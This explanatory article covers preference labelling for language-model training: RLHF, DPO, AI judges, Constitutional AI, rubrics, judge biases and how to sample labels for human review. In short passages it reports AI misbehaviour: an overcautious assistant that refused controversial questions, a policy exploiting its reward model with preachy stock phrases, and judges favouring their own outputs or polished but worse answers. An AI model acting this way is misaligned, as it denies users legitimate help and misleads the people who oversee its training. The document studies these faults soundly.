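# Hybrid preference pipelines: AI-generated labels, human review and reinforcement learning from human feedback

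## Preference labels from people and from models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This gives it wide knowledge, but it tends to continue a question as if it were the opening of a web page instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further, and preference pairs are one of the main kinds of data they use. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. Comparisons are useful because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also capture qualities, such as tone, that nobody knows how to express as a formula.

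Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made preference pairs important. Developers fit a scoring model to people's choices, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the same procedure with a language model making the choices. In a hybrid pipeline, a model usually makes most of the preference labels, while people supply the criteria, review some of the labels or make some themselves.

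### One pair, from label to training

Suppose a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Lambert uses this prompt to show how far two responses can differ in style alone. Response A calls the reaction normal and suggests practising once and choosing the one or two points that matter most. Response B tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. In RLHF, the developer's current model writes both responses, and a paid labeller reads them and picks one, say A.

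OpenAI did this at scale for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts, then had contractors rank the resulting model's responses. The comparison set contained 33,000 prompts. To save time, each contractor ranked between four and nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

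Labellers cannot read every response that a model will write during training, so the developer needs something that predicts their choices. This is the reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. The link between these numbers and people's choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

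If response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73, because the prediction depends only on the difference. A single score therefore doesn't show whether a response is good, only how it compares with another response to the same prompt.

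To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so a surprising label changes the scores more than an expected one. Disagreement among labellers limits the gap between the scores. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the two scores are about 1 apart, whereas if all 100 prefer A, training keeps pushing them further apart.

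Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for the last step. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, receives a prompt and writes a response. The reward model scores the response, and PPO changes the policy's parameters, in deliberately limited steps, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. No labeller sees these responses; InstructGPT went through this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The reward model is reliable only on text fairly close to what it was fitted on, so developers subtract a penalty for drift and maximise the average of

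r(response) − β × log[π(response) / π_ref(response)],

where π is the probability of the response under the policy, π_ref its probability under the model as it stood before this stage, and β the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a response that scores 1.5 but has become about 148 times as probable as before (the logarithm of 148 is 5) counts for only 1.0. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into a few odd responses that happen to score well.

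Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Its derivation starts from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution: a policy that multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives β × log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

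loss = −log sigmoid(β × log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β × log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]).

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to six billion parameters on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, and found that DPO did at least as well as PPO. A wrong label under PPO distorts the reward scores, which then distort the policy, while under DPO it directly trains the policy away from the better response.

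### When a model makes the choice

Both losses need only a chosen response and a rejected one, so a developer can replace the human labeller with a language model. This model, called the judge, reads the prompt and the two responses and returns A or B. Lambert traces the term RLAIF to Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which the judge compares responses against written principles. Using a judge doesn't change the training steps, but it does change where the mistakes in the data come from and whose values the data reflect.

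The most obvious reason to use AI-generated labels is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a frontier model costs less than one cent. At those prices, labeling 100,000 pairs would cost about $100,000 or more with people and less than $1,000 with a model.

Speed matters almost as much, because preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one. According to Lambert, a data vendor typically delivers weekly batches over about six weeks; the buyer often discards much of the early batches while revising the instructions, and must book specialist labellers for mathematics or code weeks ahead. By the time the data arrives, the developer may have a newer model whose responses differ. An AI judge can label responses as soon as the model generates them.

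Some developers also doubt that people can judge the harder material at all. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, argue that as models approach or pass human ability, labellers find it harder to tell which response is better, and their labels become a worse guide. The argument is plausible for a long proof or a large piece of code, but much weaker for the presentation example. It also raises a problem for hybrid pipelines, because a person who cannot judge the responses is poorly placed to correct an AI judge. Cao and colleagues still hold that human oversight is necessary.

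A drawback of model labels is that their errors tend to be systematic. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high-noise and low-bias, while model labels are low-noise and high-bias. Suppose labellers pick the worse response a quarter of the time, at random. With enough pairs, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss still ranks the responses correctly, though with narrower gaps between their scores. But if a model judge picks the longer response whenever two are close in quality, the reward model learns to favour length, and collecting more labels from the same judge will not correct this. Researchers have also found that model judges favour their own responses over those of other models, and a second model used as a check may share the fault. "Low-bias" slightly overstates the case for human labels, since Lambert also lists preferences for flattery and length among the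 problems of human preference data.

Developers also hesitate because it is unclear who has the authority to decide what a model should prefer. Even in ordinary RLHF, it is hard to say whose preferences the model ends up with. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, paid to follow instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote, on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. An AI judge makes the question harder, because its choices depend on its own earlier training, perhaps at another company, as well as on the criteria it is given. Where those criteria are vague, the earlier training determines its choices in ways that nobody in particular decided.

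### Where people enter a hybrid pipeline

Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a publisher's summary of one chapter of Lambert's book, describes the usual compromise, in which people label the hard or sensitive cases and AI labels the bulk of the data. How the leading laboratories divide the work is not public. Lambert reports that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests that they have not found AI judges a full replacement. Sending hard cases to people is only one way of involving them, and they can contribute at five points in the pipeline.

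1. Writing the criteria. Before labelling starts, someone decides what "better" means and sets it out as instructions, principles or a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, often with weights. A poor criterion can affect every label that follows.

2. Labelling a seed set. People label a small number of pairs, and the developer uses these to guide the judge or to see how well its choices match theirs.

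3. Reviewing chosen labels. A routing rule selects particular items, for instance those on which the judge seems unsure, and a person confirms or replaces the label.

4. Auditing a random sample. People label randomly drawn pairs independently of the judge, and the rate of disagreement gives an estimate for the whole data set. Reviews of hand-picked hard items cannot give that estimate, since hard items are not typical.

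5. Testing the trained model. People compare its responses with those of an earlier or rival model on prompts that played no part in training.

The last of these can expose faults that inspecting labels would not. During training, OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user, but in the final tests it asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers cared about most. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's in 85% (± 3 points) of comparisons. In a separate check, labellers who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

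A developer who refers to "human oversight" of AI labels may mean any of the five, and they have very different effects. Criteria guide the judge but don't identify wrong labels. An audit can show that 15% of the labels are wrong and still leave nearly all of those in the training data.

### What counts as an error

Reviewers and auditors both assume that a label can be wrong, and for some pairs it clearly can. If the prompt is a sum, one response may have the right answer and the other a wrong one. If the user asked for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, anyone can check whether a response complies. In the presentation example, no fact settles which response is better. A labeller who wants sympathy will choose A, and one who wants to get on with it may choose B. Even where facts matter, Lambert notes that the chosen response is often only better than the other, not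 correct, so both may be wrong.

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who had not gone through the same screening agreed with one another on 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high for such a complex task, and they cite an earlier summarization project in which the researchers themselves agreed with one another 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had just one contractor label most of its comparisons, so for most pairs the data cannot show whether a second person would have chosen differently.

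In most work on preference labels, "error" means disagreement with a human reference chosen by the developer. The reference might be one labeller, the majority of several, a specialist, or the people who wrote the criteria, and the choice can greatly change the measured error rate. For example, if 60% of people prefer the first response in every pair, a judge that always picks the first response will disagree with a randomly drawn labeller on 40% of the pairs, but with the majority of a large panel on almost none.

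A label that a person has made or verified, and that the developer treats as the reference, is usually called a gold label. Some gold labels would have been different if the developer had asked different people, and the majority's preference is not always the best reference. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may wish to give more weight to labellers from that group.

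## How a model generates preference labels from written criteria

To label a preference pair with a judge model, a developer obtains two responses, includes them in a prompt to the judge, and converts its output into a label. Choices at each step can change which response is labeled as preferred.

### Sampling the responses and prompting the judge

The model in training usually writes both responses. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and draws one, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so two samples would be identical and useless as a pair. At temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) sampled both responses at temperature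 1.

The judge sees the pair inside a longer prompt, which Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, built from task instructions, a few optional worked examples, the item with its two responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=", which the judge continues with "1" or "2". The written criteria belong in the instructions. The paper's short instructions essentially asked which response was better, while its detailed ones resembled the guidelines for human labellers. For the user panicking about a presentation, short instructions leave the judge to decide whether sympathy or brevity matters more. Detailed instructions could state that a reply to an anxious user should acknowledge the anxiety before giving advice, a criterion that favours response A.

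A developer can also prompt the judge to generate reasoning before it chooses. Lee and colleagues first prompted the judge to explain which response was better, then added the explanation to the prompt and requested the "1" or "2". They tested these variations with PaLM 2 Large, a 2023 Google model, and counted how often its choice matched a human label.

| Judge's prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
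|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

Each figure is based on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs and has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller differences mean little. Adding eight examples to the detailed instructions clearly reduced agreement on summaries, to 69.8%. The choice of judge model affected agreement far more than the wording of the prompt. With the best summary prompt, PaLM 2 Large matched 78.0% of the human labels, PaLM 2 Small 73.8% and PaLM 2 Extra-Small 62.7%.

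Human labellers agree with one another on an estimated 73 to 77% of the pairs in the same summary data. Comparing the judge's 78% with that range favours the judge, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on summaries for which the human labeller had expressed high confidence. An average can also hide weak spots. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that a basic judge agreed closely with people on some categories of prompt but had notable deficiencies on others.

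### Reading a probability instead of a verdict

The judge's output includes probabilities as well as a choice. Suppose the judge sees response A first and response B second, and gives the token "1" a probability of 0.67 and "2" a probability of 0.29, with the rest spread over other tokens. These numbers, like those in the next few paragraphs, are invented for illustration. Rescaling these two probabilities to sum to one gives 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. This is a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only that the judge preferred A.

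Training on a soft label p for response A needs a small change to the reward model's loss:

loss = −p × log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A)).

A soft label of p = 0.70 has the same effect as 100 labellers of whom 70 chose A, and the loss is lowest when A scores 0.85 higher than B. But the label comes from one model and may poorly predict how 100 people would choose.

The probability deserves this trust if the judge is well calibrated, meaning that it is right on about 70% of the pairs to which it gives 0.70. According to Cao and colleagues, models trained only to predict text can be well calibrated with a suitable prompt, but later training for helpfulness tends to make them overconfident. The experience of Bai and colleagues fits this. When their judge had no helpfulness training and gave no reasoning, soft labels led to much better results than hard ones, though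 this was a qualitative impression. For written reasoning, they switched to a judge trained for helpfulness because it reasoned better. Its reasoning usually made the winner explicit, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1.

The remedy was to clamp the probabilities, lowering any above 0.6 to 0.6 and raising any below 0.4 to 0.4. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of 4.6, and the clamped label of 0.6 to a difference of 0.41. Clamping discards most of the information about which cases are clear, but without it the trained models gave more extreme responses. A looser clamp, at 0.2 and 0.8, helped less.

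### When the verdict changes with the order

Suppose the developer shows the judge the presentation pair again with B first. The judge gives "1" a probability of 0.57 and "2" a probability of 0.38, which rescale to 0.60 for B and 0.40 for A. Each response won when it came first, so a label from a single query would have depended on the order, which has nothing to do with quality.

Lee and colleagues handled this by querying the judge in both orders and averaging the results, which here gives A (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55. With 0.55 as a soft label, the target score difference is only 0.20, so the pair has little influence on the reward model. If the developer rounds 0.55 up to a hard label for A, this near-tie counts as much as a pair on which the judge was almost certain. The developer could also drop every pair whose verdict flips, but this would leave the training set without close cases.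 Other options are to send flipped pairs to a person or, if there are many pairs, to estimate the judge's average lean towards one position and subtract it.

The scores from the two orders are worth storing separately, because their average can hide a bias toward the response that comes first. A judge that scores response A at 0.50 in both orders has no preference between the responses. A judge that scores A at 0.98 when it comes first and 0.02 when it comes second also averages 0.50, but it strongly favors whichever response comes first.

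Querying the judge twice, once in each order, doubles the cost. Querying once in a random order is cheaper and turns the position bias into noise that can average out over a large data set. Always putting one model's response first, such as the newer model's, is best avoided because the position bias then becomes a bias for or against that model.

### Repeated samples and several judges

A judge that reasons before choosing can reach different verdicts on different attempts, so the developer can sample its reasoning several times at a temperature above 0 and take the majority verdict or the average probability. Cao and colleagues describe this as effective for mathematics problems, where a single chain of reasoning can be wrong but still look plausible.

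Results for preference labels are less consistent. Bai and colleagues found that averaging five samples slightly improved results on 438 comparisons written by Anthropic's researchers. Lee and colleagues found that averaging several samples lowered agreement with human labels. The findings may differ because the Anthropic comparisons had intended answers that better reasoning could find, while many of Lee and colleagues' pairs were matters of taste. Averaging therefore needs testing on the task at hand.

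Pooling several judges works the same way, except that the votes come from different models. A developer can also vary the criteria while keeping the same model. Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, which led to a notably more robust reward model than using a single principle throughout. Manning adds tournament ranking, which ranks responses to the same prompt through a series of comparisons. It advises that leading general-purpose models are usually good enough as judges, and that training a dedicated judge is mainly worthwhile for highly specialised tasks or private criteria.

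### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from December 2022, was the first well-known hybrid pipeline. Human labellers compared responses for helpfulness, as in ordinary RLHF. For harmlessness, people wrote the principles and a few example judgments, and a model made all the labels. One practical reason for the split was that Anthropic's crowdworkers had tended to reward evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. To fix this with human labels, Anthropic would have had to collect a new set, whereas rewriting a principle takes minutes.

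In the supervised phase, the researchers started from a model they had trained with RLHF only for helpfulness. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour. People had written 42,496 of these, and a model had written the rest. In one example, a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model suggested an app. The researchers then asked the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it replied that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the answer, it advised the user against the idea. The model critiqued and revised its answer to each prompt four times, each time guided by one of 16 principles drawn at random.

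The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful responses to keep it useful. The revisions were generally less harmful than the originals, and the first revision usually produced most of the improvement. This was true even though many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference.

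For the reinforcement learning phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate judge received the conversation, one principle and both responses. Under one of the principles, the judge had to pick the less harmful response, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, which made up about 43% of the total, trained one reward model on the whole set, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

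Crowdworkers compared the models by conversing with two at a time and choosing between their responses at each turn. At a given level of helpfulness, they rated the model trained with AI harmlessness labels significantly more harmless than the models trained with human labels alone. The model trained with AI labels was also almost never evasive. When trained for too long, it became preachy and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", an early case of a policy exploiting its reward model.

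A change in instructions complicates this comparison of AI and human labels. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels, it asked workers only to choose the more harmless response, which probably favoured evasion. For the final comparison, it told evaluators to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. This put the model trained on the older human labels at a disadvantage, so part of the gap may come from the new instructions rather than the quality of the AI judge. The result still supports Anthropic's argument that written principles are easier to update than a collection of labels.

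Bai and colleagues said they chose their principles ad hoc, for research purposes, and recommended that a larger set of stakeholders redevelop them. The number of principles did not significantly affect how harmless the revised responses were.

### What Anthropic's 2026 constitution changes

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. The accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, states that Anthropic uses the document at various stages of training, and that Claude itself uses it to produce training data. These data include conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. A ranking of responses is a set of preference labels, so Anthropic still uses the 2022 method in some form. The announcement does not specify how many rankings are used in training or how many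 of them people check.

The form of the criteria has changed more than the procedure. Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, while the new one is a long document that gives reasons. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain the change using the example of the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics". They worry that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the user may learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the user. In the presentation example, a judge applying the rule would rank a reply that sends the user to a therapist above both A and B.

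Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules have advantages, including being predictable and making violations easier to identify, and they keep a few absolute prohibitions. A reviewer can quickly see whether a label follows the rule about professional help, but it is much harder to show that a label misapplies a long document that calls for judgment, and two careful reviewers may well disagree about it. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, but the document leaves a good deal to the person or model interpreting it.

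### Rubrics

Rubrics break quality down into items narrow enough to check one by one. Manning distinguishes hard rules, which a response must satisfy, from principles, which it can meet to varying degrees. People can write the items or approve ones that a model drafts. A model, often called the grader or verifier, then decides whether each response meets them.

A rubric for the presentation prompt might give 3 points for acknowledging the user's anxiety, 5 for a step the user can take before tomorrow, and 2 for not blaming the user for it. Response A calls the reaction normal and suggests practising once, so it meets all three criteria and scores 10. Response B gives advice but tells the user to stop overthinking, so it scores 5, and A gets the preference label. If the rubric's author adds 6 points for a reply of under 25 words, and only B is that short, B wins by 11 to 10 because of the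 weight on the new criterion, even though the grader's judgments on the other three are the same.

Because the grader scores one response at a time, the order of responses can't affect the scores. The scores can also serve directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, without preference pairs. Writing a rubric for every prompt is expensive, and Manning suggests starting with one base rubric for a whole domain.

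Letting a model write the rubrics could cut the cost further, but so far models leave out much of what people would include. *RubricBench* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human ones and measured recall, roughly the share of the human criteria that the model's rubric also contained. CheckEval had the highest recall, 53.8%, probably because it starts from high-level criteria that people have curated.

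A missing criterion can reverse the preference label. In one *RubricBench* case, a user asked for code to do something that was not feasible as requested. The human rubric required the response to acknowledge this, while the model's rubric was a checklist of implementation details, such as the use of particular libraries. An honest response with a narrower scope passed under the human rubric but failed under the model's, while a response that looked complete but misled the user failed under the human rubric and passed under the model's.

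*RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness in medicine, using HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model-written rubrics captured some of the general intent but missed the detailed clinical criteria. Showing the model a few example rubrics helped only modestly. Retrieving rubrics for similar questions and fine-tuning on human-written rubrics both worked better. The versions that reasoned before writing produced rubrics less like the human ones.

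A model's rubric may differ from the human one and still be sound, or it may include a valid point that the person forgot. Similarity scores count such differences against the model, so the reversed verdicts in *RubricBench* are stronger evidence than the similarity scores in *RubricRAG*. Together, the two results suggest using models to draft rubrics and having people add what is missing, especially requirements that depend on expertise or on noticing that the request is flawed.

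### How well models apply a rubric

Even a good rubric can produce wrong labels if the grader misapplies it. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested how well GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human annotators when grading reports by AI research agents on 2,593 criteria. It measured agreement with macro F1, which gives equal weight to the grader's performance on criteria the response meets and on criteria it fails, with 1 as perfect agreement. When each criterion was simply met or not met, the graders scored between 0.72 and 0.76. HealthBench had reported 0.709 for its own grader. The best human agreement was still at least 12 to 17 points higher.

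With a third option for partial credit, the scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good reports from bad. Some of the drop comes from having more options, since random guesses match less often among three answers than between two. Yes-or-no criteria still look safer for a developer who needs labels that people can check.

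*Rubricon* (2026) compared four graders with experts on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs, using two prompts. The wording of the prompt again affected agreement with the experts, and GPT-5 mini came closest to them. In eight repeated runs, GPT-5 mini's judgments agreed with one another on 97.2% of the criteria. This figure measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a grader that misread a criterion the same way every time would score 100%.

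Researchers have been comparing automatic essay scores with teachers' scores for years. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviewed 65 studies of language models and found that agreement varied greatly, even within single studies. Agreement tended to be higher when the model had a detailed rubric and example essays. It was also higher on well-known public essay collections than on small sets of classroom work, so a grader that does well on a standard benchmark may do worse on private data.

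### Systematic errors in judges

Position bias is the easiest of a judge's systematic errors to measure, because the developer only has to swap the order of the responses. When Lee and colleagues did this with summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, Small on 21% and Extra-Small on 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first response and the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second, so a correction worked out for one judge may be wrong for another.

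*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) gives more recent figures for 50 judges with openly available weights. Across eight benchmarks, the judges picked the human-preferred answer 57.7% of the time on average when asked once, and 62.5% when their results were averaged over both orders of the answers. The gain was much larger on one of the easier benchmarks, from 69.0% to 81.5%. The leading commercial models may well do better, but a developer who uses a small open model to save money should expect some order effect.

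Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer is sometimes better. The adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark separates length and polish from quality by making the more impressive-looking answer the worse one. The same 50 judges had a median accuracy of 89% on LLMBar's easy pairs but averaged 48.3% on the adversarial ones. Averaging both orders lowered this to 45.6%, and 72% of the judges scored below chance. A rule that always picked the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%.

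Correcting one bias can lower a judge's accuracy if that bias was hiding part of another. Suppose a judge picks by position on a third of the pairs and is right half the time, while on the rest it picks the longer response and is right only 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy is about 43%. Order-averaging removes the position effect, so length decides every pair and accuracy falls to 40%.

Balancing the lengths of the two answers did not solve the problem either. On a length-balanced part of the adversarial set, the order-averaged verdicts were right 48.2% of the time, so other surface features must also have misled the judges. LLMBar designed these pairs to mislead judges, and error rates on ordinary training data should be lower. The pairs still indicate how unreliable the labels become when the policy learns to write answers that look better than they are.

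Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that the judges' internal activations often contained a better answer than the verdict. A small classifier trained on those activations and human labels reached 84.6% on the adversarial pairs, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. This suggests that some judges' errors arise when they produce the verdict rather than when they process the responses. Reading the activations requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial judges.

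Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own model's responses. Measuring it requires human labels, because that model may write better answers. If a judge picks its own model's responses in 60% of pairs and people pick them in 57%, only the 3-point difference can count as self-preference. The problem is inherent in any training pipeline whose policy and judge come from the same model family, as they did in Constitutional AI and in Lee and colleagues' experiments. When every response in the data comes from one model, self-preference cannot favour one model over another, but it may still reward whichever response is closer to the judge's own style.

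Lee and colleagues warn that a judge model's social biases can pass into the labels and grow stronger during training. For medicine, law and employment, they recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard.

### Why voting does not remove a shared error

Voting works well on random errors. If nine judges each have a 70% chance of being right on any pair, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

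Now suppose that 20% of the pairs contain a long but worse response, and that every judge prefers it. On the remaining 80%, each judge is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 70%, so the developer could not tell this case from the first by the error rate alone. But the nine-judge vote is right only about 80% of the time, because it corrects nearly all the errors on the ordinary pairs and none on the pairs with a long, worse response. Adding more judges could not raise its accuracy above 80%.

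Sampling one judge repeatedly has the same weakness. As samples are added, the majority converges on the answer that judge is most likely to give for the pair. If the judge has only a 40% chance of picking the better response to a prompt, a majority vote over nine samples picks it about 27% of the time, so voting makes the error more consistent. Readers may also mistake the nine votes for strong confidence.

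Using different models helps to the extent that they fail on different pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges belonged to 21 model families, yet most did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs, so a majority vote among them would probably have repeated the error. For the same reason, agreement among judges is weak evidence that their labels are correct. In earlier work that Mukherjee and Sitaram cite, judges that agreed closely with one another could still fall well short of human agreement. Swapping the order of the responses works where voting fails because the order itself causes the error. No equally simple swap exposes errors caused by polish, flattery or a confident tone, and finding those requires a reference from outside the panel, usually a person's label.

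## Choosing which labels people review

Suppose a judge has labelled 10,000 preference pairs, and 2,000 of the labels are wrong, meaning they disagree with the human reference. The developer doesn't know which ones and can afford only 700 human reviews. At Lambert's price of $1 or more per human label, reviewing everything would cost at least $10,000, about as much as having people label the data from the start.

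The developer might use the 700 reviews to correct as many labels as possible, to estimate how many are wrong, or to improve the final model as much as possible. The best pairs to review depend on the goal.

### Selection rules

The simplest rule is to draw 700 pairs at random. One label in five is wrong, so reviewers find about 140 errors. The other rules are meant to find more errors by selecting pairs whose labels are predicted to be wrong, or to select pairs where an error would do the most harm.

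Developers often have people review the labels on which the judge has low confidence. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) describes a basic version of this method for labelling search results. The developer subtracts the judge's second-highest rescaled probability from its highest and sends the items with the smallest gaps to people. In the presentation example, the judge's average over both orders was 0.55 for response A and 0.45 for B. The gap is 0.10, so this pair would be among the first that people review.

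A developer can also set a confidence threshold and have people review every label below it. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tests thresholds meant to keep the accepted labels at a target level of agreement with people, such as 85%. Setting the threshold at 0.85 reaches that target only if the judge's confidence is well calibrated. Unlike a fixed number of reviews, a threshold targets a given quality for the labels that people don't review, but the number of reviews is harder to predict.

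Both versions depend on the judge being less confident when it is wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured this for a commercial judge. On pairs of responses with matching styles, a randomly drawn error had lower confidence than a randomly drawn correct verdict about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another comparison, the figure was 76%. On prose with no reference answer, every language-model judge in the study was close to chance but confident, so a low-confidence rule would miss many of the errors there.

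Another rule is to review pairs on which several judges disagree, or on which a second model rejects the first one's label. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used groups of models to look for errors in existing data sets. The more confidently the models disagreed with a label, the more likely it was to be wrong, and larger groups detected errors better. This rule misses errors that all the judges share, because nobody reviews pairs on which they agree.

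*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) compared a second model's objections with careful human checks. The data were English sentences translated into formal logic, where right and wrong are much clearer than in preferences. Two reviewers trained in logic found errors in 42.5% of 275 items from one data set and 42% of 100 items from another. The model, Gemma 4, rejected only about 3% of the correct translations in the first data set, so reviewers who followed its objections wasted little time on correct items. With this guidance, reviewers had to check fewer than 20% of the items to reach 90% accuracy, compared with over 76% without it.

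Human corrections can account for only part of that saving. Raising the first data set from 57.5% to 90% accuracy requires about 90 corrected translations, but 20% of 275 items is only 55. The model also proposed replacement translations, which must account for the rest.

A developer who has fitted a reward model to the judge's labels can use its scores to look for errors. For each pair, the margin is

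margin = r(chosen) − r(rejected),

where "chosen" means the response that the judge preferred. A large positive margin means that the label fits the pattern of the judge's other labels. A margin near zero means that the reward model sees little difference between the responses, and a negative one means that it prefers the response the judge rejected, even though it was fitted to that label. Margins can therefore expose a label that is out of line with the rest, including one that the judge gave with high confidence. They are less useful against a consistent bias, such as a preference for length, because the reward model learns the same bias and gives the wrong labels large positive margins.

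A developer may also put high-stakes pairs first, even if the judge is probably right about them. Suppose the judge has a 5% chance of error on a pair about the safe dose of a medicine and a 45% chance on the presentation pair. If the developer considers a dose error 100 times as harmful, the expected harm is 5 for the dose pair and 0.45 for the presentation pair, so reviewers get the dose pair first. This rule helps only if the reviewers are reliable, which developers often take for granted. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on AI safety testing in mental health, cites a review that found most methodology sections in major RLHF papers gave no figures for agreement among labellers.

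### Measuring the error rate

Suppose reviewers check 700 randomly chosen pairs from a data set of 10,000 and find 140 errors. Because every pair had the same chance of selection, the sample's 20% error rate is an unbiased estimate for the whole data set, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at the 95% confidence level.

Now suppose that the 1,000 labels with the lowest confidence contain 500 of the errors. If all 700 reviews go to this group, reviewers find about 350 errors, two and a half times as many as with random selection. But half of the labels they review are wrong, which greatly overstates the error rate for the whole data set. They also learn nothing about the other 9,000 labels, because the reviews would give the same results whether those labels contained 1,500 errors or 15.

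To correct many labels and still estimate the error rate, the developer can give every pair a known chance of review, with a higher chance for suspicious pairs. Each error that reviewers find then counts in inverse proportion to that chance:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ (wrong_i / π_i).

The sum runs over the reviewed pairs, N is the number of pairs in the data set, wrong_i is 1 if the reviewer rejects the label and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the pair's chance of review. Suppose 600 reviews go to the 1,000 suspicious pairs, so that π is 0.6, and 100 go to the other 9,000, so that π is 1/90. On average, reviewers find 300 errors in the first group and about 17 in the second. The weighted total is 300/0.6 + 17 × 90, or about 2,000 errors, which is correct. Reviewers also find more than twice as many errors as they would under random selection. However, the margin of error is wider than under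 random selection, at between 6 and 7 points, because each error found in the second group counts as 90.

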